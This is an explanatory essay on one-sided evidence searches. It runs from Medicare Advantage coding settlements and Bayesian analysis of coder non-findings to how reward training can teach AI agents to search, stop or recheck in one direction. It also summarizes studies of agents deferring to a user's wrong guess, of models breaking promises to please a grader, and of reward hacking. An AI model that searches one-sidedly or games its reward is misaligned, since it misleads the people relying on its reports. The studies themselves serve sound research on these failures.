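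The other $11.5 million concerned diagnoses of morbid obesity from 2018 to 2023. The government alleged that patients' charts contained body mass index readings inconsistent with the diagnosis. A low reading directly contradicts the diagnosis, so it is much stronger evidence than a coder's failure to list a code, which may be the coder's mistake. A former Aetna coding auditor brought this part of the case and received about $2 million.

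Cigna paid $172.3 million to settle allegations that it submitted and failed to withdraw inaccurate codes, according to the Department of Justice's *Cigna Group to Pay $172 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. A settlement does not establish what the law requires, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The government's suit against Anthem, another large insurer, may test the evidence more fully. It alleges that Anthem failed to identify and remove inaccurate codes through its chart reviews. As of January 2026, the two sides were due to keep exchanging expert evidence until March 2027.

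### What does a non-finding prove?

Whenever UnitedHealth's coders did not list a submitted code, the government treated the code as unsupported, while UnitedHealth treated the omission as meaning almost nothing. How much an omission proves depends on how often submitted codes are wrong and how often coders miss a diagnosis that is there.

Suppose an insurer has submitted 1,000 codes, of which 10% are unsupported. A coder who hasn't seen the submitted codes reads the charts, misses 20% of the documented diagnoses, and never lists an unsupported one. These rates are invented for the example.

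The coder will list none of the 100 unsupported codes and will miss 20% of the 900 supported ones, or 180. Of the 280 codes missing from the coder's list, 100 are unsupported, so a missing code has a 36% chance of being unsupported.

If a second coder reads the charts independently, that coder will find 144 of the 180 supported codes that the first one missed. That leaves 136 codes that neither coder found, of which 36 are supported and 100 (74%) are unsupported. After a third independent reading, about 7 supported codes remain among the 107 that nobody has found, so the unsupported share rises to 93%.

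The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. With *u* for the share of codes that are unsupported, *m* for the rate at which coders miss a documented diagnosis, and *n* for the number of independent coders who failed to find the code:

- probability that the code is unsupported = *u* / (*u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*ⁿ)

For one coder, this gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.36. Before anyone reads the chart, the odds that a code is unsupported are 1 to 9. A non-finding is five times as likely when the code is unsupported (100%) as when it is supported (20%), so each independent non-finding multiplies the odds by five. The odds are 5 to 9 after one non-finding, 25 to 9 after two, and 125 to 9 after three.

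The answer depends heavily on the starting rate. If only 2% of codes were unsupported, one miss would raise the probability to 9%, and two misses would raise it to 34%.

### When coders miss the same things

The calculation for two or three coders assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. That is reasonable if they miss diagnoses because their attention lapses. But if a page is missing from the chart, every coder will miss what was on it.

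Suppose that 90 of the 900 supported diagnoses are on missing pages, and that each coder overlooks one in nine of the other 810, or 90. The first coder still misses 180 in total, so the probability after one reading is still 36%. The second coder finds 80 of the 90 diagnoses that the first overlooked, but none of those on the missing pages. That leaves 100 supported codes alongside the 100 unsupported ones, so the probability is 50% instead of 74%. A third reading raises it only to 52%, and no number of further readings of the same incomplete chart can raise it above 53%.

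| Coders who did not find the code | Misses are independent | Half of first misses are due to missing pages | All misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 74% | 50% | 36% |
| 3 | 93% | 52% | 36% |

This matters for Poehling because, for visits from 2014 to 2016, UnitedHealth sent certain charts to a second coder, who worked blind. The government cited these double readings as evidence that the coders' lists were reliable. A second reading strengthens the inference that a code missed twice was unsupported, but much less if both coders worked from the same incomplete or illegible chart. Requesting the missing pages or looking at the records of another visit would be a better second check.

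The audit figures suggest that fewer than 36% of UnitedHealth's disputed codes were unsupported. If auditors found support for 89% of them, about 11% were unsupported. Coders who miss 20% of documented diagnoses would produce that result if only about 2.4% of all submitted codes were unsupported. If 10% of submitted codes were unsupported, coders would have to miss about 90% of documented diagnoses to produce it.

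Part of the explanation may be that auditors and coders did not always read the same chart. Insurers choose and submit the charts for these audits. If a patient's diabetes appears in the notes from one visit but not another, a coder who reads only the second set will correctly leave it out, and an auditor who reads the first set will correctly accept it. The formula would still count this as a miss by the coder.

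### Delete, keep or look again

With the invented rates, an insurer that deleted every code its coder did not find would remove 180 supported codes along with the 100 unsupported ones. Its list would fall from 1,000 codes to 720, when the true number is 900, and Medicare would pay too little. An insurer that kept every code would still list all 1,000, including the 100 unsupported ones.

On this evidence, UnitedHealth was therefore entitled to add diagnosis codes that its coders listed without automatically deleting codes that they did not list. Anyone can check a diagnosis that a trained coder points to in a chart, but when the coder does not list a diagnosis, the most likely explanation in this example is still that the coder missed it.

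Ignoring the non-findings altogether is harder to defend. In the example, a non-finding raises the probability that a code is unsupported from 10% to 36%, and all 100 unsupported codes are among the 280 the coder did not find. The insurer could have someone check only those 280. This reviewer would know which diagnosis to look for and should miss less, because finding one named diagnosis in a chart is easier than listing every diagnosis it contains. The insurer could find every unsupported code with 28% of the work of a full audit.

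Coders sometimes accept an unsupported diagnosis, so a few would go undetected. If the true share of unsupported codes is closer to 2%, the insurer would also check many more supported codes for each unsupported one it found. But it has already paid to collect and read the charts.

### Three different duties

The cases involve three easily confused duties: auditing every code, conducting in good faith any review the insurer chooses to do, and following up on a warning sign.

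Neither side in Poehling claimed that insurers must audit everything. The government accepted that insurers can generally rely on the codes doctors submit, and both sides expected some errors. An insurer would not break any duty the government asserted in that case merely by never reviewing a chart.

The Ninth Circuit has supported, at least as a legal theory, a duty to act in good faith when an insurer chooses to conduct a review. This duty concerns how the insurer designed the search, so the relevant evidence includes instructions to coders, internal emails and decisions about which results to compare. UnitedHealth's reviews are a difficult case because the reading itself was not one-sided. Its coders were supposed to list everything, but the company then used the lists to add codes and not to question existing ones. Segal did not have to decide whether that counts as a review designed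 not to reveal errors.

The duty to follow up a warning sign is the most contested. The government asserted it against UnitedHealth and Aetna, and the *Kane* decision supports it. Segal's report weighs against it, because she required an established debt, not just a possible one. On this view, an insurer can leave a doubtful code unexamined, and the debt remains only possible unless someone else examines the code.

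An insurer could also easily avoid a duty that only required it to follow up warning signs. If it asked its coders only for diagnoses not yet on file, it would get no warning signs about the existing codes. It would then face less legal risk than an insurer that asked for a complete list. Only a duty that covers the design of the review, as in Swoben, removes that advantage.

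## Why would an agent trained by reward learn to search one way?

A company's managers can decide to run a one-way review, but an AI agent can end up running one without anyone deciding that it should. This can happen because training makes the agent less likely to search in ways that lower its score. The list of 1,000 diagnoses from the first section shows how.

### What each search earns

Suppose the 1,000 diagnoses belong to 1,000 patients with one record each. The agent can search a record for a missing diagnosis to add, or check whether the listed diagnosis is unsupported and should go. Each search costs $20, and each code is worth $1,000. In the original example, each kind of search found 80 errors in 1,000 records, so the chance of finding one is 0.08 per record. The agent's average earnings per record are:

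- searching for additions: 0.08 × $1,000 − $20 = $60
- searching for deletions, if the agent loses $1,000 for each one: 0.08 × (−$1,000) − $20 = −$100
- searching for deletions, if the agent neither gains nor loses from them: 0.08 × $0 − $20 = −$20

A search for deletions saves whoever pays for the codes $80 a record on average and costs $20, so it is worth $60 to them, as much as the agent earns from a search for additions. But the agent loses money searching for deletions even when they carry no penalty, so the cost of searching is enough to make the search one-sided. An agent with no stake in deletions would be indifferent to searching for them only if searching were free.

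In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) modeled agents with these incentives who must spend effort to find evidence. In their model, the agents look only for evidence they want to supply, so they never conceal anything.

Developers of AI search agents often penalize searching, mainly to save time and computing costs. *RetroAgent* (2026) describes an agent that plans how to make a molecule from available ingredients. It earns a reward only if it finds a complete route, and loses 0.02 points for each call to a chemistry model beyond the twentieth, up to 0.3 points. By contrast, the agent in *LexiHorizon* (2026) gets a small bonus for each use of a tool, provided that its answer earns some reward.

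A modest penalty for searching can teach an agent to search less. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trained two versions of a model to answer questions about images. Their rewards were the same, except that one version lost 10% of its score for a correct answer if it had searched at all. On one set of questions, the version without the penalty searched 99.0% of the time and got 58.5% right, while the penalized version searched 63.4% of the time and got 54.7% right. The penalized version was also less accurate on the other four sets, including one on which it still searched for 91% of the questions. Because the penalty applied to every search, the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty can make an agent search in only one direction.

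### One step of learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that observes a situation, takes an action and receives a score, called a reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For an AI agent built on a language model, the model is the policy, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it. In one of the simplest methods, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a positive total reward makes the whole sequence of actions more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

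A real model has billions of parameters, but one is enough to show the process. Let θ set the probability *p* that the agent searches a record for deletions, through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

- *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

At θ = 0 the agent searches half the time. Suppose each search for deletions earns −$100 on average and skipping it earns nothing. The gradient, which measures how quickly the expected reward changes as θ rises, is then:

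- *p* × (1 − *p*) × (−100) = 0.5 × 0.5 × (−100) = −25

The first 0.5 is how often the agent tries the search. The second comes from the size of the adjustment after each try, which shrinks as an action becomes nearly certain. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives this rule for any number of actions.

Training moves θ a small step in the direction that raises the expected reward. With a step size of 0.01, θ changes by 0.01 × (−25) = −0.25, and the probability falls from 0.50 to 1 / (1 + e^0.25), or about 0.44. Repeating the calculation gives the following probabilities, with the search for additions starting from the same point:

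| Updates | Searches for additions (+$60) | Searches for deletions, if unrewarded (−$20) | Searches for deletions, if charged (−$100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 54% | 49% | 44% |
| 10 | 79% | 38% | 13% |
| 100 | 98% | 6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

These figures are average rewards, but real training uses individual attempts, whose rewards vary. A search for additions loses $20 on 92% of records and gains $980 on the other 8%, so a run of losses early in training could discourage the agent from making these searches. A search for deletions never gains money. If deletions count against the agent's reward, it loses $20 when it finds nothing and $1,020 when it finds an error, so getting better at finding unsupported codes lowers its score.

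Even a tiny search cost can affect what an agent learns under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method. As Lin and colleagues describe it, GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose that four of eight attempts search for deletions at a cost of $20, the other four do not, and the attempts are otherwise equal. The raw scores are −20 and 0, and the adjusted scores are −1 and +1. The adjusted scores would be the same if the search cost only $2. In a long task, other differences between attempts would usually weaken this effect.

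### Does the agent have to intend it?

The calculation doesn't require the agent to know that it is avoiding unsupported codes, or even that it receives a reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward in this kind of training strengthens whatever computations came before it. An agent rewarded for putting away trash may come to care about trash without thinking about the reward.

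Selection can have the same effect on people. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulated 100 research labs that could publish new findings only if they were positive. Labs that published more were more likely to pass their methods on to new labs, with small random changes. At the starting values, a lab has a 5% false-positive rate and produces about 0.08 publishable findings per round. The model's formulas imply that a lab making the least possible effort would have a 67% false-positive rate and produce about 0.68. Effort fell when it was allowed to evolve, even though the simulated labs could not plan or cheat. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) corrected some coding errors in the simulation, and their conclusions did not change.

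An agent can learn to search one way without intending to, but AI agents may sometimes have such an intention. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader, the process that scores them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies of each version on documents saying the grader rewarded finishing the task, and others on documents saying it rewarded honesty. A late version broke an explicit promise in order to finish the task 87% of the time after the first set of documents and 9% after the second. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

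*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews cases in which models earn high scores in ways their developers did not intend. In one benchmark, the model gave an explicit rationale in its written reasoning in 72% of such cases. A one-sided search could therefore be a habit left by training or a deliberate way to please the grader, and we could not tell which from the list of searches alone.

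### Stopping at the first good result

The same incentives affect when an agent stops. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 for a report that cites at least one document supporting a particular answer. Half of the available documents support it, each costs $20 to read, and the agent can read up to three. If it has found no support, reading another document is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $20 = $480. Once it has found support, another document would cost $20 and earn nothing, so the agent stops.

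In 1,000 reports, the agent stops after one favorable document 500 times, so half of its reports contain no counter-evidence. If it always read three documents, only 125 reports would contain none. On average, two-thirds of the documents in a report are favorable, although the true share is half.

Yet exactly half of the 1,750 documents the agent opens across the 1,000 reports (875) are favorable. The bias comes from ending searches when the findings are favorable, so it appears within individual reports and disappears when someone pools the documents from all of them.

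Stopping a search early can be justified. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) says an agent should stop when another document would improve the decision too little to justify reading it. This rule can also end a search after one document, but only if more evidence is unlikely to help the person deciding, regardless of which answer the agent is rewarded for.

An agent can influence a decision by choosing when to stop collecting evidence, even if it has no control over what the evidence shows. *Collective Sampling* (2023) models people with conflicting interests who all see the same evidence and choose only when to stop collecting it. If any one of them can end the search alone, they learn too little.

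### Rechecking only the bad results

As described earlier, physicists measuring the electron's charge looked harder for mistakes when a result surprised them. A reward can teach an agent to look harder for mistakes when a result is unwelcome. Checking a result takes effort whichever way the mistake runs. But if the agent's reward rises with the size of the effect it reports, finding a mistake that made the effect too small raises the reward, and finding one that made it too large lowers it.

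Suppose an agent analyzes 100 datasets in which the true effect is always 10. Bugs in its code raise the result to 15 in ten of them and lower it to 5 in another ten. The average is still 10. If the agent rechecks only the results below 10, it fixes the ten low ones and leaves the ten high ones. The average rises to 10.5, which is 5% too high, even though every correction was right and the number of wrong results fell by half.

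*When to Request Evidence?* recommends nearly the opposite pattern for a decision-maker who relies on a biased agent. If the agent might manipulate a request schedule that ignores its earlier reports, the decision-maker should be more likely to ask for further evidence after reports that favor the agent's preferred outcome. The agent has its own reasons to recheck unfavorable reports.

### When does the argument fail?

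Searching for deletions becomes worthwhile if the reward depends on the accuracy of each entry. If the agent earned $1,000 for every error it corrected, it would earn $60 a record from either kind of search. Such a reward is hard to design, partly because someone must be able to tell which corrections are right.

Rewarding an accurate total would not be enough. The original list had the correct total of 1,000 despite its 200 errors, so an agent rewarded for a correct total would have no reason to correct the errors. Beniers and colleagues explain a related problem that Dewatripont and Tirole studied in *Advocates* (1999). If pay depends only on the final decision, it is hard to motivate one person to look for arguments both for and against a proposal, because finding one of each cancels out and leads to the same decision as finding nothing.

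The asymmetry also disappears if one search reveals both kinds of error and the agent must report both. The agent then can't look for additions alone, but it may stop looking altogether. If each deletion costs it $1,000, one reading of a record earns $80 from additions, loses $80 from deletions and costs $20, for a net loss of $20. If deletions cost it nothing, the same reading earns a net $60. Reading is also profitable when unsupported codes are rare enough. With 20 unsupported codes on the list instead of 100, and the same chance of catching each, the agent would earn a net $44 a record even if each deletion still cost it $1,000.

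Training also has little effect on choices the agent rarely makes. In common methods, as *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) notes, the size of an action's update scales with the action's probability. Suppose an agent starts out checking 99.9% of records for unsupported codes. It will rarely discover that skipping a check earns more reward. By the calculation above, at a cost of $100 a record, the probability of checking would take about 1,000 updates to fall to 50%. So a habit instilled before this training can survive a short run, but may not survive a long one.

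Rare exploration also makes a lost habit hard to restore. Once the probability of searching for deletions has fallen to 0.1%, bringing it back to 50% would take about 1,700 updates with the reward raised to +$60. If an agent never makes the search at all, it never receives the new reward and can't learn from it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the same warning about tasks that a model never completes successfully. The remedy for those tasks is to train the model on examples first or to start with an easier version of the task.

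Other training may make an agent honest enough to search both ways despite the reward. In the simple model, that training would have to add the equivalent of more than $20 a record to the value of checking for deletions, or more than $100 if the agent pays for them. How far such training carries over is uncertain. Rogero reports that when Anthropic used human feedback to train a model that had learned to cheat on its tasks, the bad behavior disappeared from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Training that penalizes only false statements could also miss the problem, because an agent can search one way without saying anything false.

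### What a firm knows and a trained policy may not

A firm that runs one-way reviews often knows what it is avoiding, as UnitedHealth's emails to CMS showed. Budgets and instructions to coders can also show that someone considered a two-way review and rejected it. Some firms may know less, because employees can inherit a one-way procedure without learning why it exists, as the labs in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation inherit their methods.

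In an AI agent, the choice may leave no such trace. Training can make a search less likely by changing the agent's parameters, without needing to store a reason. After 1,000 updates in the example, the agent searches for deletions in one record out of 1,000. Its logs show the searches it made, and they look the same as they would if nobody had ever suggested searching for deletions. If someone asks the agent why it did not look for unsupported codes, its explanation may be a guess.

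A language model that never checks for unsupported codes while working can still know from its earlier training that charts contain them, and may say so when asked. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.8 chose data summaries that it could recognize as poor.

The developers may have better evidence than the agent can give. They wrote the reward and can calculate how much reward each kind of search receives. If they also saved versions of the model during training, they can run an early one and a late one on the same records and see whether the model stopped searching for deletions.

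## Do AI search agents look for evidence against their first answer?

Some current AI agents search just as thoroughly after a user suggests a wrong answer, while others look mainly for evidence that supports it. The experiments that show this gave no extra reward for any particular answer, so they measure habits the agents already had, and training on a one-sided reward would start from those habits. A few other studies compare agents with and without reward-based training, but they rewarded correct answers or finished tasks, regardless of which side the evidence favored.

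### A wrong guess before the search

Xiao and Yu built small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. A typical question asks who wrote a fictional set of tables. Three documents support the correct author, three support a wrong one, and the rest are about other things. The documents supporting the correct author are better evidence because they are firsthand records from the time, while those supporting the wrong author are later attributions.

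The agent can take eight actions in total. Each action is either a keyword search, which returns up to three titles with short previews, or opening a document to read it in full. In the control runs, the agent receives only the question. In the test runs, the user also names the wrong author as the likely answer, says they are unsure and asks the agent to check. Each model searched 200 collections under both conditions. The researchers tested ten models but left Claude Fable 5 out of this comparison because it returned too many empty responses.

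Counter-evidence here means any document that supports the correct author. An agent can fail to find such a document, find one but not open it, or open one and still give the wrong answer. The table shows how often each happened with and without the wrong guess.

| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Found counter-evidence | Opened it | Gave the wrong author after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
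| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
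| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

The two GPT-5.6 models lost the most accuracy. The loss came from how they searched, since they rarely gave the wrong author when they did open counter-evidence. Qwen3-Next usually still found the counter-evidence but opened it less than half as often. GLM-5 and Haiku searched and read almost as before, but gave the wrong author much more often after reading the documents that contradicted it. Three of the Claude models showed no detectable harm, but Haiku's loss shows that not every Claude model is resistant.

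The GPT-5.6 models failed to find counter-evidence partly because of how they worded their queries. Luna included the wrong author's name in 14% of its queries when the user offered no guess, and in 79% when the user guessed that author. The search tool matches keywords, so a query containing a name mostly returns documents containing that name. Luna read only evidence for one side, but it is hard to tell whether it preferred supporting evidence or simply copied the user's words into the search box.

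The agents may also have been deferring to the user. When the user suggested the correct author instead, accuracy rose by up to 30.5 points (for Luna). When the researchers asked the agents to state their own guess before searching, accuracy changed by less than 10 points in either direction, and the change was statistically clear only for GLM-5. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how agents treat an answer someone else suggests than of how they treat their own first guess. The comparison is imperfect because an agent's own guess about an invented person contains different information from a name the user supplies.

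### Does an instruction to look for counter-evidence help?

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on six of the models, always with the wrong guess in place. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading answer before finishing. The other told it to open at least one source supporting each candidate it had seen. The table shows the changes from no instruction, in percentage points.

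| Model | Search for evidence against: opened counter-evidence | Search for evidence against: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
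| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The GPT-5.6 models had failed to find opposing evidence, and telling them to search for it worked well. Sol regained nearly all the accuracy it had lost. Telling the same models to read both sides helped about half as much, probably because that instruction covers only the candidates an agent has already seen, and an agent that has searched for one name may have seen only one.

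For the other models, opening counter-evidence and answering correctly did not always go together. GLM-5 already opened these documents without the instruction, and adding it barely changed what the model read. Its accuracy still rose by 30.1 points, so the instruction must have changed how it used the evidence. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate.

An agent that reads both sides has three documents for each author, so it must still recognize that firsthand records are better evidence than later attributions. MiniMax was poor at this even without a planted guess, naming the wrong author in 23% of the runs in which it had opened a document for the right one. Telling an agent to argue against the leading answer may also backfire when that answer is correct, because the agent then looks for reasons to abandon it.

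The researchers call these tests exploratory, and they did not try the instructions on Haiku, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The documents were typically only 17 or 18 words long, so an agent could often tell from the preview alone which author a document supported. In a long medical record, an agent would have to read much more to learn which side a page supported.

### The first result and the dead end

Claude Opus 5 resisted a wrong suggestion from the user, but the order of the search results still affected it. In another set of collections, Xiao and Yu made sure the first page of results contained one document for the right answer, one for a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. They swapped the order of the first two. The agents had three actions, enough to search once and open both of those documents.

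Putting the document for the wrong answer first made Opus 5 adopt that answer 26 percentage points more often. The effect was clear in nine of the ten models and ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax. When the researchers supplied all the evidence in full, they detected an order effect in only one model. The two set-ups differ in more than one way, but the comparison suggests order matters more when an agent has to choose what to read.

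Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it saw the wrong document first but also opened the right one. In the other 142 runs, it gave the wrong answer about 40% of the time. A rule to open both documents would help an agent like this. It would help MiniMax less, because MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 66% of the runs where it had opened the right document.

An agent's earlier searches can also keep it on the wrong track. In a third set of collections, some agents started with a record of ten searches that had followed a dead end. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search every time when it started fresh, 87% of the time after ten irrelevant searches of similar length, and 23.5% of the time after the dead end. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches. Describing the record as the agent's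 own work or as someone else's made no detectable difference, so attachment to its own effort does not seem to be the cause.

### Testing guesses in a number game

An agent that forms its own guess can also fail to challenge it. The number game described earlier, which Jhaveri and colleagues adapted from Wason, has no user to please and no search engine to mislead the agent. In each of 45 rounds, the agent states its current guess at the rule, proposes three numbers and learns whether they fit the rule.

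In one example, the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even, and the agent starts with 12, −36 and −36. It guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal, then tests 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6. Both fit the rule, so it keeps its guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have shown that the guess was wrong.

The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of eleven set-ups. The models are now old, and the most capable was Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every set-up, the agent proposed more numbers that fitted its guess than numbers that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and agents in set-ups with a higher ratio tended to find the rule more often.

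Two instructions borrowed from research on people were meant to correct this. One asked the agent to pick a feature of the previous example and test numbers with the opposite feature. The other called triples that fit the rule "DAX" and all others "MED", and asked the agent for the rule behind each. Triples that contradict the agent's guess about DAX then fit its guess about MED, so an agent that tends to confirm its guesses may test them too.

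| Average share of games in which the agent found the rule | No added instruction | Think in opposites | Find both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with extended reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues summarize the improvement as a rise from 42% to 56%, which matches the average for the set-ups with extended reasoning. Without extended reasoning, asking for both rules lowered the success rate. The instruction may therefore help only models that can work out what would count against their guess.

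The number of contradicting tests only partly explained success. With the opposites instruction, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests stayed almost the same. Turning on extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. As with GLM-5, counting the tests on each side does not show how well an agent uses the results.

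Training can make the habit last without the instruction. The researchers recorded the tests that two Qwen3 models proposed while following the opposites instruction, then trained the same models to propose such tests without it. Both models improved at the number game. They also improved at a game in which a player must discover which objects switch on a machine, though less than when they were given the instruction directly. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the smaller model solved 60% within six attempts, up from 33% before this training. The larger model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

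### What happens when the reward is for correct answers?

*EchoSpec* examines what search agents learn from reinforcement learning, the training described in the previous section. Its agents answer questions by searching a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They can search up to four times, and each search returns three passages. The questions need more than one step. For example, to find where a film's director was born, an agent must first find out who directed the film.

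The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the method used for an earlier agent, Search-R1. This method gives a reward only when the final answer matches the correct one. They removed the evidence for some questions from the collection, so the right response was to abstain (decline to answer). Before training, the model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, that fell to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs.

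The reward explains the fall. Wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. The agent therefore maximizes its expected reward by always guessing, however little evidence it has found.

However, the 47% makes the untrained model look more careful than it was. Every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. Much of what training removed was a general reluctance to answer, which had little to do with whether the evidence was available.

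Training also made the agent better at finding evidence. The researchers added false claims to the collection and looked at questions each agent could answer without them. With one false claim present, the trained agent found the passage containing the true answer 72.0% of the time, versus 52.6% for the untrained model. The reward encouraged searches that led to an answer but gave the agent no reason to report that a search had failed.

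### Why repeated claims end a search early

To study repetition, the researchers wrote a short false claim and added as many as eight reworded copies of it to the collection. The true passage was still there, but the copies crowded it out of the top search results. The agents also stopped searching sooner. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question with the original collection and about 1.9 with eight copies added.

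Search stopped just as early when the eight copies stated the true answer. Those copies raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57% across the tested agents, while eight false copies lowered it to 5–9%. The agents were stopping at the first answer they saw, whether or not it was true.

When agents found the true passage, they still switched to the false answer in 25–34% of cases with eight copies, about the same as with one copy. When they missed it, they switched in 70–85% of cases. Finding the passage may not explain the whole difference, because the agents that found it may have had easier questions. But repetition seems to have misled agents mainly by keeping them from finding the passage.

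The training added only a little to this weakness. With eight false copies, Search-R1 switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 61% for the model it was trained from.

### A remedy that needed examples as well as a new reward

The remedy in *EchoSpec* has two stages. In the first, a larger model answers questions with a hint that names the articles leading to the true passage. The researchers keep the successful searches, delete the hints and train the smaller agent to imitate them. In the second, they train the agent with a new reward:

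- +1 for a correct answer after finding the true passage, or for abstaining when the evidence is missing
- +0.25 for a correct answer without finding the true passage
- 0 for abstaining when the evidence is available
- −0.1 for a wrong answer

The agent can also earn a small bonus for reaching the true passage and the articles that lead to it, whatever it then answers.

The penalty for wrong answers sets a minimum level of confidence for answering. Suppose an agent has found the true passage and has a probability *p* of answering correctly. Answering earns *p* − 0.1 × (1 − *p*) on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. This threshold is still low; a penalty of 1 would raise it to 50%.

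GRPO, a common training method, would have undone this design because it divides scores by how much they vary within a group. A penalty of 0.1 can then count as much as one of 10, just as a small penalty for searching could in the previous section. When the researchers trained an agent this way, it soon refused to answer 61–79% of the answerable questions. They therefore subtracted the group's average score but left out the division.

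The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The first three result columns are for collections with eight false copies, and the last is for questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted.

| Training | Switched to the false answer | Found the true passage | Answered correctly | Abstained when evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
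| New reward only | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| Examples only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| Examples, then new reward | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

Even with the new reward, the agent did not search past the repeated claims until it had seen examples of doing so. This fits the earlier point that a reward cannot strengthen behavior an agent hardly ever tries.

Making an agent search longer was not enough either. When the researchers forced Search-R1 to keep searching, it averaged 3.18 searches per question but still switched to the false answer 55.5% of the time.

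Even with the full remedy, the agent was far from reliable. With eight false copies, it answered only one question in six correctly. It abstained on 37.6% of the questions whose evidence was missing, still less often than the untrained model, and on 27.8% of those whose evidence was available. A version based on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, distinguished the two cases better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively, but the researchers trained it only once. The method also requires questions for which the developers already know where the true evidence is, and outside a test collection they often won't know.

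### Do trained agents answer too soon?

In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced SeekBench, which tests whether agents have enough evidence when they answer. They report that agents trained by reward answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. That figure comes from an appendix, and the main results are quite different.

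The main results come from 28,493 runs by versions of Qwen2.5-7B, including four agents trained by reinforcement learning. A language model judged whether each set of search results was clear and contained enough information to answer. The untrained model answered without reaching such results in 63.1% of its runs, compared with 35.3% for the trained agents. Search-R1 had the lowest rate, at 22.6%. The 76.5% figure comes from a separate analysis of when agents answered, and the paper does not reconcile it with the lower rate for trained agents. It is not good evidence that training makes agents answer too soon, because the direct comparison in the same paper suggests the opposite.

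This can be consistent with the loss of abstention in *EchoSpec*, although the two seem to conflict. A reward for correct answers gives agents a reason to look for evidence that exists, but not to abstain after finding that the evidence is missing. The labels in SeekBench are also rough, since the trained agents answered correctly only 31.6% of the time even when the judge considered the evidence clear and sufficient.

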